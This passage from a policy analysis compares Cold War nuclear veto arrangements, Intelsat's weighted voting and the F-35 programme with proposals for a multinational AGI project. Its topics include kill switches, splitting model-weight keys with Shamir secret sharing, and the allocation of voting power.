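The keys were not foolproof either. In 1960 an RAF launch officer accidentally armed a Thor missile by leaning on the American keyway. Engineers began fixing the fault on all the missiles, but another launch officer remembered looking for ways round the dual key as "a game we all played". Twigge and Scott think it possible that British crews could have armed their missiles in a crisis. They find it virtually inconceivable that the Americans could have overridden the British veto, because only one American took part in each launch. Britain had the more secure veto because its people ran the sites. In an AI project, the lead country would probably have this advantage, because it would employ most of the people running the machines.

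### Coded locks on American bombs

The United States had a bigger version of the same problem on the European mainland. Under NATO's nuclear sharing, it still keeps nuclear bombs in allied countries for allied pilots to carry in a war. By the early 1960s, some allied aircraft stood on alert with the bombs already attached. An American memo published by the National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified documents, warned that allied forces "could easily help themselves" to such weapons without American consent. Congress's atomic energy committee wondered whether the United States had legally "lost possession" of them, according to archive text reprinted in OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence*. According to the National Security Archive, President Kennedy stopped sending weapons to the allies until there were plans to put locks on them.

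In June 1962, the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) ordered locks for every nuclear weapon in NATO commands, whether for allied or American forces. The main device was an electromechanical switch, later known as a permissive action link, which kept the weapon from working until someone entered a preset number. For bombs that could not take the switch quickly, the stopgap was a combination lock over the socket for the arming plug. Officers at any level of command could hold the number, so Washington could decide how far from the bomb to keep it.

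Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, listed four things such a lock might do, in rising order of technical difficulty: stop a lone psychotic, satisfy the legal and political requirements of American control, prevent unauthorised use by American or allied troops in a crisis or a battle, and keep a weapon useless after an organised group or a foreign power had seized it. Wiesner expected the available locks to work well against the psychotic and to deter the troops. They could not fully deal with a seizure, because that would take a weapon that destroyed itself when someone tried to bypass the lock, and nobody had developed one.

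Once the locks were in place, the United States could stop an allied aircraft from using its bomb by withholding the code, and the ally could stop the mission by keeping the aircraft on the ground. The vetoes were unequal, since an ally's refusal to fly didn't prevent a nuclear attack by other forces.

### A fleet that needed everyone's agreement

The Multilateral Force would have given the allies a share in the missiles themselves. In June 1962 the United States told them that it saw no urgent military need for such a force but would join one if they wanted it. Under the terms in the State Department's *Instructions for the Permanent Representative to the North Atlantic Council (Finletter)*, the members would jointly own, finance, control and crew about 200 medium-range missiles at sea. Each ship would need sailors of about three nationalities, so that none predominated.

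By the following March, the plan called for 25 or more surface ships, probably converted cargo vessels, with up to eight Polaris missiles each, according to Press' *Details Of Nuclear Force Proposals* (1963). The crews would have their own uniform and flag, and Washington expected the Europeans to pay more than half the cost. Submarines would have been harder to destroy, but surface ships cost half as much to operate and suited mixed crews better, according to the official history published by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, America's most senior military officers.

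Firing the missiles would have required a unanimous decision, so the United States, like every other participant, could have vetoed a launch. According to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record*, an account of a White House meeting in February 1963, American officials argued that the allies would find the force more attractive if the United States exercised its control at the top, as the other members did, instead of keeping special control over the warheads at every level. This would have required a change to the American law on custody. Kennedy hesitated, then seemed to accept the idea on the understanding that the unanimity rule would stay. The American veto would then have depended less on custody of the warheads and more on the requirement for consent.

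The Europeans would probably have gained little in return. Their veto could not have made a reluctant president fire, and because it covered only 200 missiles at sea, the United States could still have used the thousands of weapons it controlled elsewhere. American officials did suggest that the American veto might not be permanent. Time's *NATO Facts Without Flowers* described a fleet that some kind of executive body would eventually control, and reported that only West Germany and Italy were visibly enthusiastic.

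The allies tested only the mixed crew. From mid-1964, the American destroyer *Claude V. Ricketts* spent eighteen months with sailors from seven NATO countries on board, according to Priest's *In Common Cause*. About half the crew came from outside the United States, according to The Big Nickel's *Mixed-Manning Demonstration Was a Success*. The captain said the voyage had left him even more convinced that mixed crews were militarily feasible, according to a report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive. The trial is decent evidence that sailors from different navies could run a warship together, but it did not test whether their governments could agree to fire a nuclear missile.

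By then the project was close to failure. France had opposed it from the start, and so had Britain's military chiefs. The Labour government that took office in London in October 1964 proposed a different joint force. President Johnson complained to advisers that "one cannot push a thing if everyone's against it", and on 17 December he told American officials not to press for a binding agreement. The Joint Chiefs' history attributes the failure partly to Germany's position. Washington had promoted the fleet as an outlet for German nuclear ambitions, and other Europeans' fear of those ambitions helped to defeat it. Neither joint force won approval in 1965, the State Department notes, and the allies settled for consultation in the Nuclear Planning Group.

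### Switches and locks for AI

In January 2026, Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, published a detailed AI counterpart to these schemes. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* describes a hypothetical project with nine founding governments: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The author has no plans to develop the idea further and expects many of the details to be wrong, but spelled them out so that other people could find the faults.

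Half of the project's compute would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. The project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, "if technically feasible", so that nobody could unlock them unless two thirds of the founders agreed. These measures are mainly meant to prevent the United States from taking full control of the data centres once they have produced AGI. They would therefore have to do what Wiesner thought hardest, which was to defeat a government that already has physical possession of the technology.

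Any one founder could switch off the chips, but unlocking the weights would take six of the nine, so any four could keep them locked by refusing. The six could unlock the weights without the United States, and with half the compute outside American territory, they might even be able to run the model against American wishes. The project's voting rules would forbid this, since the United States would hold 52% of the votes and deployment would need two thirds, but the locks wouldn't prevent it. An American negotiator would surely notice that none of the nuclear arrangements allowed a group of allies to launch without the United States.

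States might be even less willing to accept the kill switches. In a footnote, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a newsletter edition of the same proposal, concedes that the United States might not agree to them. It offers a milder version in which each founder owns a fixed fraction of the chips and can destroy only its own if it thinks the others are breaking the agreement. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* instead proposes collective off-switches, with states allowed to intervene alone only in extreme cases. Those switches would also be a check on the international body that controlled the compute.

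Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes chips that would start a large training run only if they found cryptographic signatures from every party. Belfield compares this to "distributing a veto". In a related design, a small extra processor on each chip would need a fresh signed certificate at regular intervals, and the chip would slow down or stop without one. This design could also end a run already under way.

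Belfield proposed these features mainly to make smuggled chips useless, not as a check on the lead country. In the same paper's plan for an allied AI project, American agencies guard the data centres, which are in the United States, and Washington most likely makes the decisions after notifying or consulting its partners. If the partners held signing keys, they could physically block those decisions without having a legal right to do so. The United States would have strong reason to demand a promise that they would not.

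### How to split a secret

Forethought suggests dividing the weights with Shamir's secret sharing, a method the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. The weights of a frontier model fill a very large file, so in practice a project would encrypt the file with one short key and split the key. Each government gets a number called a share. Rebuilding the key takes a chosen number of shares, and fewer shares reveal nothing about it.

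Suppose three governments want any two of them to be able to recover a secret, the number 7. They calculate "modulo 11", which means that they divide each result by 11 and keep only the remainder. Someone picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line f(x) = 7 + 3x. The secret is the height of the line at x = 0, and the shares are its heights at x = 1, 2 and 3.

| Government | Sum | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
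| A, at x = 1 | 7 + 3 = 10 | 10 |
| B, at x = 2 | 7 + 6 = 13, remainder 2 | 2 |
| C, at x = 3 | 7 + 9 = 16, remainder 5 | 5 |

Two points determine a line. If A and B meet, they find that the height changes from 10 to 2 in one step. That is a change of −8, or 3 modulo 11, so they step back once from A's point and get the secret, 10 − 3 = 7. A and C find a change of −5 over two steps. Modulo 11, −5 is 6, so the slope is again 3 and they get the same secret. B and C also find a slope of 3, and stepping back twice from B's point gives 2 − 6 = −4, which is 7 modulo 11.

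A government learns nothing about the secret from its own share alone. A knows that the line passes through 10 at x = 1, but the line could still have any value at x = 0, where the secret is. A secret of 0 would give a slope of 10, a secret of 1 would give a slope of 9, and so on, with exactly one slope for each of the eleven possible secrets. Since the slope was random, A has no reason to think any secret more likely than another. A faster computer wouldn't help, because the share doesn't contain the missing information.

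When six of nine governments must agree, the line becomes a curve with five random coefficients, f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵, where s is the secret. The nine shares are the curve's heights at x = 1 to 9. Any six shares determine the curve, while any five are equally consistent with every possible secret. A real key would also need a prime far larger than 11, such as one above 2²⁵⁶ for a 256-bit key.

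The same arithmetic can settle the American objection about being left out. The project could split the secret into two numbers that add up to it, such as 4 and 3 for a secret of 7. The United States would keep the 4, and the other eight founders would share the 3 so that any five of them could recover it. Opening the weights would still take six governments, but one of them would have to be the United States. This resembles the Thor arrangement, except that a committee would hold the British key.

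The mathematics is sound, but it protects the key only once the key has been split. Whoever generates the key could keep a copy, so the founders would want to generate it jointly, each contributing a random part that the others never see. The weights are a bigger worry, because training produces them over weeks or months, and anyone who copies them from the training machines before they are encrypted doesn't need the key.

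### A model in use

Shared keys work best for a model in storage. To run it, the holders have to unlock the weights and load them into chips in a building that some government controls. If the project unlocked its model for daily work in Virginia, the United States might be able to copy the weights from the machines and no longer need the other holders' keys. It could then run the copy in an ordinary commercial data centre, which would have no kill switch.

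The usual technical reply is confidential computing, which some of Nvidia's data-centre chips already support. The chip keeps data encrypted outside a protected area, so the machine's owner can't simply read it. It also signs a statement of which software it is running, using a key the manufacturer built in. Partners could release their shares only to chips with a valid statement that they are running agreed software, such as a program that answers questions with the model but has no function for exporting the weights.

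Signed statements from protected processors are not yet reliable evidence when a government owns the building that houses them. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a security company described TEE.fail, an attack using equipment that cost less than $1,000. They attached a device to a computer's memory, extracted secret keys from protected Intel and AMD processors and used them to forge the signed statements. This also let them defeat Nvidia's protection. The makers generally treat this kind of physical tampering as outside what their products defend against, but a host government could take as long as it needed to carry it out.

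Partners would also have to trust the manufacturer. Nvidia is an American company, and an American government willing to seize a data centre might also order Nvidia to sign false statements. The partners could ask for chips that accept new software only if several countries have signed it. They have some leverage because making the chips requires Dutch machines and East Asian factories.

Chips that need several governments' approval before starting a training run are much further off. In 2024 Belfield wrote that research had begun and the results could go into coming generations of chips, once they no longer cost too much or harmed performance. Forethought's condition about technical feasibility shows that this was still an open question in January 2026. A witness told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the technical, institutional and legal capability for an AI "off-switch" still had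 to be built (openparliament.ca). No government has announced a frontier data centre that requires this kind of joint approval.

Spreading the data centres across several countries is a cruder safeguard, but it needs no new technology. If the United States seized the American half of the project's compute, the partners could switch off or destroy the rest. A training run that needs three months on all the chips would then take at least six. The delay would give the partners some bargaining power, though less if the United States could add chips from its own companies. Losing the other half would hardly affect the use of a finished model, because running a model takes far less compute than training it. Dispersal also gives spies more buildings from which to steal the weights, which is partly why Belfield prefers to keep everything in one heavily guarded place.

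Even a perfect kill switch could only turn off every use of the model at once. If nine governments used the model for medical research and for defending their networks, and one partner discovered that Washington was also using it to track political opponents at home, that partner could not stop the tracking without stopping the other work too. It might well tolerate a good deal of abuse before shutting down its own defences. Approval for each job, along the lines of Belfield's signatures, would let partners block some uses and allow others. But they would have to know what each job really involved, and they would be relying on the lead country's description.

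### When the partners can't be reached

More key holders mean more ways for an urgent defence to fail. Suppose each of the nine founders has a 90% chance of answering an emergency request within an hour, and their delays are unrelated. All nine would answer in time in only 39% of emergencies, but at least six would do so in 99%. A six-of-nine rule is therefore much safer against delay than unanimity, as long as the delays are unrelated. In a war they might not be, because the attack that created the emergency could also cut the lines between the capitals.

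Kill switches have the opposite weakness, because one mistake is enough to cause a shutdown. If each of the nine founders had a 1% chance per year of triggering its switch wrongly, through an error, a hacked system or a disloyal official, the chance of at least one wrongful shutdown would be almost 9% per year. Requiring any two founders to act together would cut this to about 0.3%, on the same assumption, but it would also prevent a founder from stopping an abuse that no other founder had noticed.

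The partners could approve some uses in advance, as NATO does with its commander. They might leave a tested model unlocked for defending networks but require fresh approval for new training runs or attacks. Wiesner offered Kennedy a similar option. In an emergency, headquarters could release the code to the American officer guarding the weapon, which would restore the earlier speed of use but also the weakness in control.

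Expiring certificates would let the partners choose a balance between stopping abuse quickly and keeping the defences running when communications fail. A one-day certificate would let a partner end an abuse within a day, but a day without communications would also shut down the defences. A one-month certificate would keep the defences running through a long blackout, but an abuse could also continue for up to a month.

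## Ownership and voting: Intelsat and the proposals built on it

Part-owners of a project can usually vote on what it builds and how it spends its money, while partners that hold only a key or a kill switch can stop the project but have no regular part in those decisions. The best-developed proposal for shared ownership of an AI project borrows from Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, which the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to build and own a worldwide network of communications satellites. The United States had a majority of the votes but could not make the most important decisions alone.

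### One dominant owner

The founding agreement was explicitly temporary. It gave each member a "quota" that fixed the member's part of the estimated $200 million cost, its share of the satellites and its number of votes (UK Foreign Office, *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System*, 1966). Giving members different numbers of votes is called weighted voting. Negotiators based the quotas on each country's expected use of the system, which they estimated from its telephone traffic. Long-distance domestic calls counted too, and calls to places like Hawaii and Guam raised the American share, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025).

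Forethought puts the initial American share at 60.1%. This looks like a slip, because the treaty's list of quotas gives 61.0% and adds up to exactly 100. Newcomers could receive at most 17% of the votes in total, and the existing members' quotas would shrink in proportion. An initial 61.0% could therefore fall no lower than 50.6%, close to the 50.5% that Forethought reports, whereas 60.1% could have fallen to 49.9% and left the United States without a majority.

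The American member was a private company, the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), which Congress created in 1962. Telecommunications companies owned half of its shares and the general public owned the rest. The president appointed three of its fifteen directors. COMSAT also managed the satellite system for all the members, and it cast 61% of the votes on the committee that supervised that work.

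The other members had some ways to monitor the manager, COMSAT. It had to give the committee any information that representatives needed to do their jobs, and it needed the committee's approval for each contract above $500,000. Members could nominate technicians to help assess the designs. They could also use inventions from the jointly funded work without paying royalties, except those related to rockets. A rocket that can launch a satellite can also carry a nuclear warhead, so the United States kept the most sensitive technology to itself.

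### Twelve and a half votes

The committee tried to act unanimously. If it failed, it decided by a majority of the votes cast, so COMSAT, the US member, could win alone as long as enough other members attended to make a quorum. But fourteen kinds of decision, including the type of satellite, the main budgets, large contracts and launches, needed 12.5 more votes than the largest member held. Under the original quotas, that meant 73.5 votes out of 100. The other members had only 39 between them, so they could not pass such a decision without COMSAT.

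| Original member | Votes |
| --- | --- |
| United States | 61.0 |
| Britain | 8.4 |
| France | 6.1 |
| West Germany | 6.1 |
| Twelve other European members | 9.9 |
| Canada | 3.75 |
| Australia | 2.75 |
| Japan | 2.0 |

Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 votes between them, four short of the 12.5 that the United States needed, so it also had to win over some Europeans. But on several matters concerning the first satellites and the basic global system, the requirement fell to 8.5 if the committee had not decided within sixty days. The votes of Canada, Australia and Japan were then enough, so the Europeans could delay the United States on these matters but not block it for good. Britain had 8.4 votes, a tenth of a vote too few to meet the lower requirement by itself.

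These numbers were probably not a coincidence. The United States had insisted on bringing Canada, Australia and Japan into the talks to counterbalance the Europeans, who were negotiating as a bloc.

Europe's hold over the fourteen matters could also weaken as Intelsat grew, because newcomers' votes counted towards the 12.5. Once newcomers had about 4.4 votes, the United States could in principle meet the higher requirement without European support, provided all the other non-European members agreed.

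In practice the committee took most decisions unanimously. This might mean the voting rules hardly mattered, or that the United States compromised beforehand because it knew it would need the votes. The satellite system worked. Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965 and covered the whole world by 1969. The Soviet Union's rival organisation, which followed in 1971, stayed small.

### Military satellites stayed outside

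In early 1964 the Pentagon hoped to share the satellites. *Memorandum From the Legal Adviser (Chayes) to the Under Secretary of State* (1964) reports that a British official had told the Americans that other European governments considered the plan a "political non-starter". Sweden and Austria reportedly said they could not join a system half reserved for the American military. Armed forces eventually built their own satellites.

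Intelsat's permanent treaty, the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971), confirmed this separation. Members had to consult Intelsat before setting up other satellite systems, unless they were "solely for national security purposes". The European Union's AI Act has a very similar exclusion. Intelsat is therefore a good precedent for sharing control of a commercial technology with strategic value, but it offers much less guidance on overseeing military projects, which its members chose to exclude.

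### How the partners got better terms

The US State Department's *Position Paper for the United States Delegation* (1964) observed that American leverage might be at its peak in the system's early years, while the country had a monopoly on the rockets and the communications technology. It predicted that the Europeans would ask for assurances about the later organisation in return for letting COMSAT manage the first one. The interim agreement accordingly committed the members to negotiate a permanent replacement, which they aimed to bring into force by 1970.

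By late 1968 Intelsat had 63 members. The United States had proposed requiring two thirds of the votes for important decisions, which would preserve its veto as long as it held more than a third. A group of European governments wanted a rule to stop any one country, or any two or three of the largest investors together, from blocking or imposing a decision. In *INTELSAT Conference Issues* (1968), a briefing paper for the American side, Doyle and Miller concluded that a permanent American veto was "not obtainable". They preferred directly banning vetoes by one or two members to reducing America's votes, because the United States could almost certainly find two other members unwilling to overrule it.

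The treaty that took effect in February 1973 gave the Europeans nearly what they had asked for and also cut the American vote. Intelsat's new board had about twenty governors, some representing one large investor and others a group of small ones. No governor could cast more than 40% of the votes, and the other governors shared any excess equally. If the American share would otherwise have been 49%, each of nineteen other governors would have gained about half a percentage point, a much larger proportional increase for a group of small countries than for Britain.

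If the board could not agree unanimously on a matter of substance, a decision needed the approval of either at least four governors with two thirds of the votes or all but three of the governors, regardless of their share of the votes. The United States, with up to 40% of the votes, could deny the others two thirds, but to block a decision it also needed three other governors on its side, or the rest of the board could outnumber it. It also needed at least three others to pass a decision of its own. COMSAT had to give up its management role by February 1979, according to Whalen's *Aerosat, A Case Study of Failure*.

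The treaty also created an Assembly of Parties in which every country had one vote. Doyle and Miller had recommended giving such a body anything that would "enhance its prestige and sense of reality" while keeping the basic decisions elsewhere. The Assembly was officially Intelsat's "principal organ" and could amend the treaty, but on general policy it could only make recommendations, to which the board had to give "due and proper consideration". An AI project's assembly could be similarly limited, so countries offered a seat would benefit from checking its powers first.

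### Intelsat for AGI

The Forethought proposal with the kill switches and divided weights, by the philosopher William MacAskill, applies the interim version of Intelsat to AI. Five of its nine founding countries are the English-speaking "Five Eyes", which already share intelligence. The other four were chosen because they are essential to making advanced chips. Taiwan is even more essential, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group to make China more likely to join later as an ordinary member.

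Ownership determines the votes. The United States gets 52%, and the other eight founders get 15% between them. Another 10% is for all countries "in good standing", meaning roughly those that have not trained very large models without permission or attacked a member. Half of that 10% is split equally and half in proportion to population. New members, including companies, can buy the remaining 23% in stages, but only countries can vote. Forethought's *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, a forum edition of the proposal, concedes that these shares underrepresent most of the world's people. MacAskill accepts this because he thinks the United States would probably not settle for less.

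The idea, according to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), is to give the partners real influence over a small number of decisions and let the United States run the project from day to day. The draft treaty counts the following as major decisions:

- which company develops the AI, and whether companies may own and sell the results
- limits on the principles that the AI must follow, such as a ban on loyalty to one country or person
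- when to deploy a model or release its weights
- whether to turn away a willing new member, and which other countries are in good standing
- changes to the treaty and its enforcement.

The list does not include the start of a training run, the annual budget, or the withdrawal of a model already in use. The United States could decide all of these alone with its 52%.

The rules on training outside the project leave another gap, which is important for military AI. Members may train a model with more than 10²⁷ calculations only if the project approves and they accept checks that the model is not learning to automate AI research. This approval is also missing from the list of major decisions, so if the Pentagon wanted to train a large model of its own, the United States could apparently approve it with its vote alone, though it would still have to accept the checks.

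### When 52% becomes two thirds

Major decisions need a supermajority of two thirds of the votes. Some of the equity may carry no votes, so a 52% share of all the equity could amount to two thirds of the votes or more.

If nobody has yet bought the 23% for sale, or if companies have bought all of it, only the other 77% carries votes. The United States holds 52 of those 77 points, or 67.5% of the vote, so it could make every major decision alone.

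| Who can vote | Total votes | American share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone, with countries buying the whole 23% | 100 | 52.0% |
| Everyone, with the 23% unsold or in companies' hands | 77 | 67.5% |
| Founders only | 67 | 77.6% |

The last row is a real possibility, because the draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members but not for non-members in good standing. Those countries might also have no board seat from which to vote, because only countries with more than 1% of the investment get one. If nearly every country qualified for the 10%, even India would receive slightly less than 1%. Intelsat let small investors combine their quotas to earn a seat, but Forethought's proposal has no such arrangement.

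If the countries in good standing can vote, the United States would lose its two-thirds supermajority once other countries bought only a little more than one of the 23 points. Otherwise, other countries would have to buy more than eleven. But excluding a would-be member is itself a major decision, so a United States that began with two thirds of the votes could keep out the buyers who would take it below that level.

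Forethought's table of proposals includes a second safeguard. A major decision needs a two-thirds majority and the agreement of at least two thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine. The United States would have to persuade five of the other eight founders, and any four of them could block it. The draft treaty in the appendix omits this condition and requires only two thirds of the vote share for major decisions. Under that text, with 77 points voting, the United States could release the model's weights or rewrite the treaty without any partner's support.

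This is probably a drafting oversight, since the condition is meant to constrain the United States on the most important decisions. Another fix would be to require two thirds of all equity, including non-voting shares. The United States would then always need nearly fifteen more percentage points. But the eight founders hold exactly fifteen between them, so until other countries bought in or got a vote, almost any one founder could block a major decision.

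### Measuring voting power

A member's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its influence. Lockwood Payton, a political scientist, cites several attempts to measure the difference, including a 1965 paper by the American lawyer John Banzhaf. The Banzhaf index covers every group of members that could pass a decision and counts how often each member is critical, meaning that the group would lose without it. A member's voting power is its share of all critical positions.

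In a hypothetical project, the lead country has 52 votes, partner A has 30 and partner B has 18. A decision needs two thirds of the votes.

| Group in favour | Votes | Result | Critical members |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lead and A | 82 | Passes | Lead, A |
| Lead and B | 70 | Passes | Lead, B |
| Lead, A and B | 100 | Passes | Lead |
| A and B | 48 | Fails | None |

The lead country is critical three times and each partner once, so the lead has 60% of the voting power and each partner has 20%. Partner A has paid for many more votes than B but has no more power. Under a simple majority, the lead country would have all the power and the partners none.

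The sentence missing from Forethought's draft treaty would require six founders to agree to major decisions. By the same count, with 77 points voting, adding it cuts the American share of voting power over those decisions from 100% to 25% and raises each partner's from nothing to a little over 9%. With the requirement, the United States can win with any of 93 combinations of at least five of the eight partners, and it is critical in all of them. Each partner is critical only when exactly four of the other seven agree, which can happen in 35 ways, so the partners are critical 280 times in total.

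These figures overstate the partners' power. The index treats every combination of yes and no votes as equally likely, but governments that rely on American troops may find it hard to vote against Washington. The United States also keeps a veto, which no partner has on its own.

### Consensus, equal votes or weighted votes

A voting rule for a shared AI project has to avoid deadlock and still protect the partners from the lead country. In *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, Posner and Sykes (2014) argue that every common voting system handles this kind of trade-off badly, and they attribute this more to the difficulty of the design problem than to the great powers. Raising the voting threshold makes the majority less likely to exploit anyone, but it also makes decisions slower and harder to reach.

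For nine members, with the lead country holding 52% of any weighted votes, the main options compare as follows.

| Rule | Who can block a decision |
| --- | --- |
| Consensus | Any one member |
| One state, one vote, simple majority | Any five members |
| Weighted votes, simple majority | The lead country |
| Weighted votes, 85% needed | The lead country, or partners with more than 15% of the votes |
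| Two thirds of weighted votes plus six of nine founders | The lead country, any four partners, or others with over a third of the votes |

In theory, consensus protects partners best, and Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) finds that security organisations favour unanimity more than other organisations do. But each new member adds another possible veto. NATO manages this partly through its silence procedure, which lets a reluctant government stand aside, and partly because the United States can act outside the alliance. A government that could act only through the project would find a partner's veto much harder to accept.

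Equal votes under majority rule make deadlock less likely, but five partners could outvote the country that supplied most of the money and technology, so that country would probably refuse to join. Forethought's overview offers a possible example in the International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining and seems to have lost the chance of American membership when it refused to adopt weighted voting. The overview is a rough note that took about twenty hours and relied partly on conversations with language models, so it is more useful for finding examples than for establishing their causes.

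The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble, shows how weighted voting can still give the minority some power. Its members' votes depend mostly on the size of their economies. Amendments and changes to the shares need 85% of the votes, so smaller countries can block them by voting together, though only the United States has enough votes to do so alone. The executive board looks for consensus first and rarely takes a formal vote. Poorer countries still complain that they have too little say, and their complaint would be stronger in a project where one country held 52% of the votes.

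Forethought's rule with both conditions seems better for allies than the IMF's. A partner with 1% of the shares still counts as one founder in nine, and the United States can't bypass its partners by selling shares to friendlier countries. But four founders could hold up an urgent deployment. Intelsat dealt with that problem by lowering the requirement after sixty days, which suits a project that needs to keep building.

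Continuing to use an AI model can be more dangerous than pausing it, and a right to block deployment does not let partners withdraw a model already in service. Partners worried about safety could ask for a lower voting threshold for pausing than for proceeding. For example, any three founders might be able to suspend a model for thirty days, after which the suspension would lapse unless six agreed to extend it.

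### Where the comparison with satellites breaks down

Forethought's history of Intelsat acknowledges several differences between satellites and AGI, but argues that none of them ruins the comparison. One is the money at stake. The history cites estimates of $23 billion for the satellite communications market and more than $600 billion for AI, and AGI could be worth vastly more. Forethought thinks this could make agreement easier, since even a small share would be worth having. This argument is persuasive for sharing profits but less so for sharing control, because members would also have more to lose by being outvoted.

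Governments also played a bigger part in early satellites than they do in AI. The United States government controlled all American launch rockets, while private companies own nearly all advanced AI chips. Forethought expects governments to become more involved as AI grows more expensive and more important to defence. Until then, a government that joined such a project would be promising to restrain companies it doesn't own.

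The military uses of AGI are a harder problem. Forethought accepts that they would matter more than those of satellites, and that the United States might be unwilling, or legally unable, to share the technology. It suggests limiting membership to the Five Eyes, or giving a few founders full access and everyone else less. It also hopes that AI might one day monitor how members use the shared models. The 2026 proposal has four founders from outside the Five Eyes, so the first option no longer applies to it. Intelsat avoided the problem by leaving out military satellites. An AI project could not separate military from civilian uses so neatly, because the same model can write software for a bank and look for weaknesses in a foreign power grid.

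Intelsat took two years to set up after Congress passed the necessary law, which was fast for an international organisation but could be too slow if AGI is close. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* instead recommends shared ownership through international investment in AI development, within a framework that a government defines. The paper claims this would be more practical than copying Intelsat, especially if time is short. Foreign investors would share in the profits, but the government that defined the framework would keep most control over military use. MacAskill himself has become more hesitant about an international project, partly because he now thinks ordinary commercial incentives are more likely to produce safe AI.

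The partners have more bargaining power in one respect than they did in 1964. The Europeans considered threatening to build a rival satellite system but realised that they couldn't. Today the United States depends on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories for its most advanced chips. Forethought thinks this would help allies get better terms but could also slow negotiations by encouraging them to hold out.

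They might not keep that advantage. Intelsat's partners accepted poor terms at first because everyone expected the American lead to shrink, and it did. The partners also had lasting leverage, since a satellite network needs ground stations in the countries it serves. Forethought's draft treaty copies the two-stage approach, with permanent arrangements due by 2045 or within five years of AGI, whichever comes first. But an American government that already had AGI might need its allies' chips and researchers much less. Forethought recognises that the United States may be less willing to trade away later influence if it expects its dominance to grow. This gives the partners a reason to put the founders' condition in the first treaty, because they may have little left to bargain with by the time they negotiate the second.

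## Joint programmes led by one country: the F-35 and the Space Station

The United States leads both the F-35 fighter programme and the International Space Station, and neither has weighted votes like Intelsat's. Partners contribute money or hardware, and in return they get equipment, work for their industries and a chance to be heard. A partner that dislikes an American decision can argue, and if that fails it can leave. The threat to leave has given partners much more influence on the Space Station, mainly because some of them supply parts that the others can't easily replace.

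### What the F-35 partners paid and received

The American company Lockheed Martin builds the F-35, a stealth fighter. Eight countries joined the United States in developing it, and the amount each partner paid determined its tier in the programme.

| Tier | Countries | Payment towards development |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Britain | About $2 billion |
| 2 | Italy, Netherlands | About $1 billion and $800 million |
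| 3 | Turkey, Australia, Norway, Denmark, Canada | Roughly $100 million to $175 million each |

According to Belfield, the tiers also reflected how much technology a country received, its ability to bid for work and its place in the queue for aircraft. Britain, as the only country in the top tier, helped write the military requirements. Belfield thinks the F-35 is a better model for an allied AI project than the physics laboratory CERN.

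The partners paid roughly $4.5 billion. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US federal programmes for Congress, has tracked the programme's costs since 2001. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025) shows how they grew, in billions of dollars not adjusted for inflation.

| | 2001 estimate | 2012 estimate | December 2023 estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Development | 34.4 | 55.2 | 87.4 |
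| Buying the aircraft | 196.6 | 335.7 | 393.8 |
| Total, including construction | 233.0 | 395.7 | 485.2 |

The partners had therefore agreed to pay about 13% of the original development estimate. Belfield puts the F-35's initial research and development cost at $400 billion, which is close to GAO's 2012 figure for the whole American acquisition programme and more than four times GAO's latest figure for development. The mistake matters because Belfield compares the $400 billion with the cost of a computing cluster for a very large future training run. Governments spread most of the F-35's cost over decades, as they bought aircraft, whereas the partners in an AI project would have to pay for the cluster before it produced anything. The F-35 is therefore weak evidence that allies would share a bill of that size.

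The F-35 also shows how late a joint programme can run. The original development ended in March 2024, more than a decade late. The cost of an upgrade called Block 4 had grown from $10.6 billion to $16.5 billion by 2021, and a reduced version is now due in 2031, five years after the full one was first due. Lockheed delivered 110 aircraft in 2024, all late, by an average of 238 days. American officials considered the partners' priorities when deciding which parts of Block 4 to keep. This is a fair example of what partners can achieve by being consulted, but the choice was only among upgrades to an aircraft they had already committed to.

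A partner can refuse to pay a larger share of the F-35's costs. GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) reports nearly a hundred rules for dividing those costs, and any departure from a rule requires the agreement of every participant it affects. Programme officials complained to GAO that these arrangements limit their flexibility. The rules give partners no say, however, over how the United States uses its own F-35s.

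The F-35 programme gave its partners valuable work, though it awards contracts mainly by competition and does not guarantee each country a share in proportion to its payment. Italy has an assembly plant, and British companies make about 15% of each aircraft by value, although Britain plans to buy only 138 of the more than 3,000 that customers want. For an AI project, the nearest equivalent would be contracts for chips, data centres and research, which could make a partner's government reluctant to leave even if it had lost every argument about safety.

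### Software, spare parts and Turkey

A country can own an F-35 without controlling its software. In 2006 Britain threatened to pull out unless it received the technology to operate and maintain the aircraft independently, but stayed after Washington gave assurances. Three years later a Pentagon official said that no partner would get the source code. Partners can prepare their own "mission data", the files that help an aircraft recognise enemy radars and missiles, but they do much of this work in laboratories in the United States. Israel belongs to none of the three tiers but negotiated permission to install some of its own electronics, so its bargaining power with Washington evidently mattered more than membership of a tier.

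The United States removed Turkey from the F-35 programme in 2019 because Turkey had bought the S-400, a Russian air-defence system. American officials feared that the S-400's radars would help Russia learn to detect the F-35. After months of American warnings, the first S-400 equipment arrived in Turkey on 12 July 2019, and five days later the White House announced that Turkey could no longer take part. Turkey had planned to buy about 100 F-35s, and its companies made more than 900 of the parts. It had already paid about $1.4 billion, but its first jets never left the United States.

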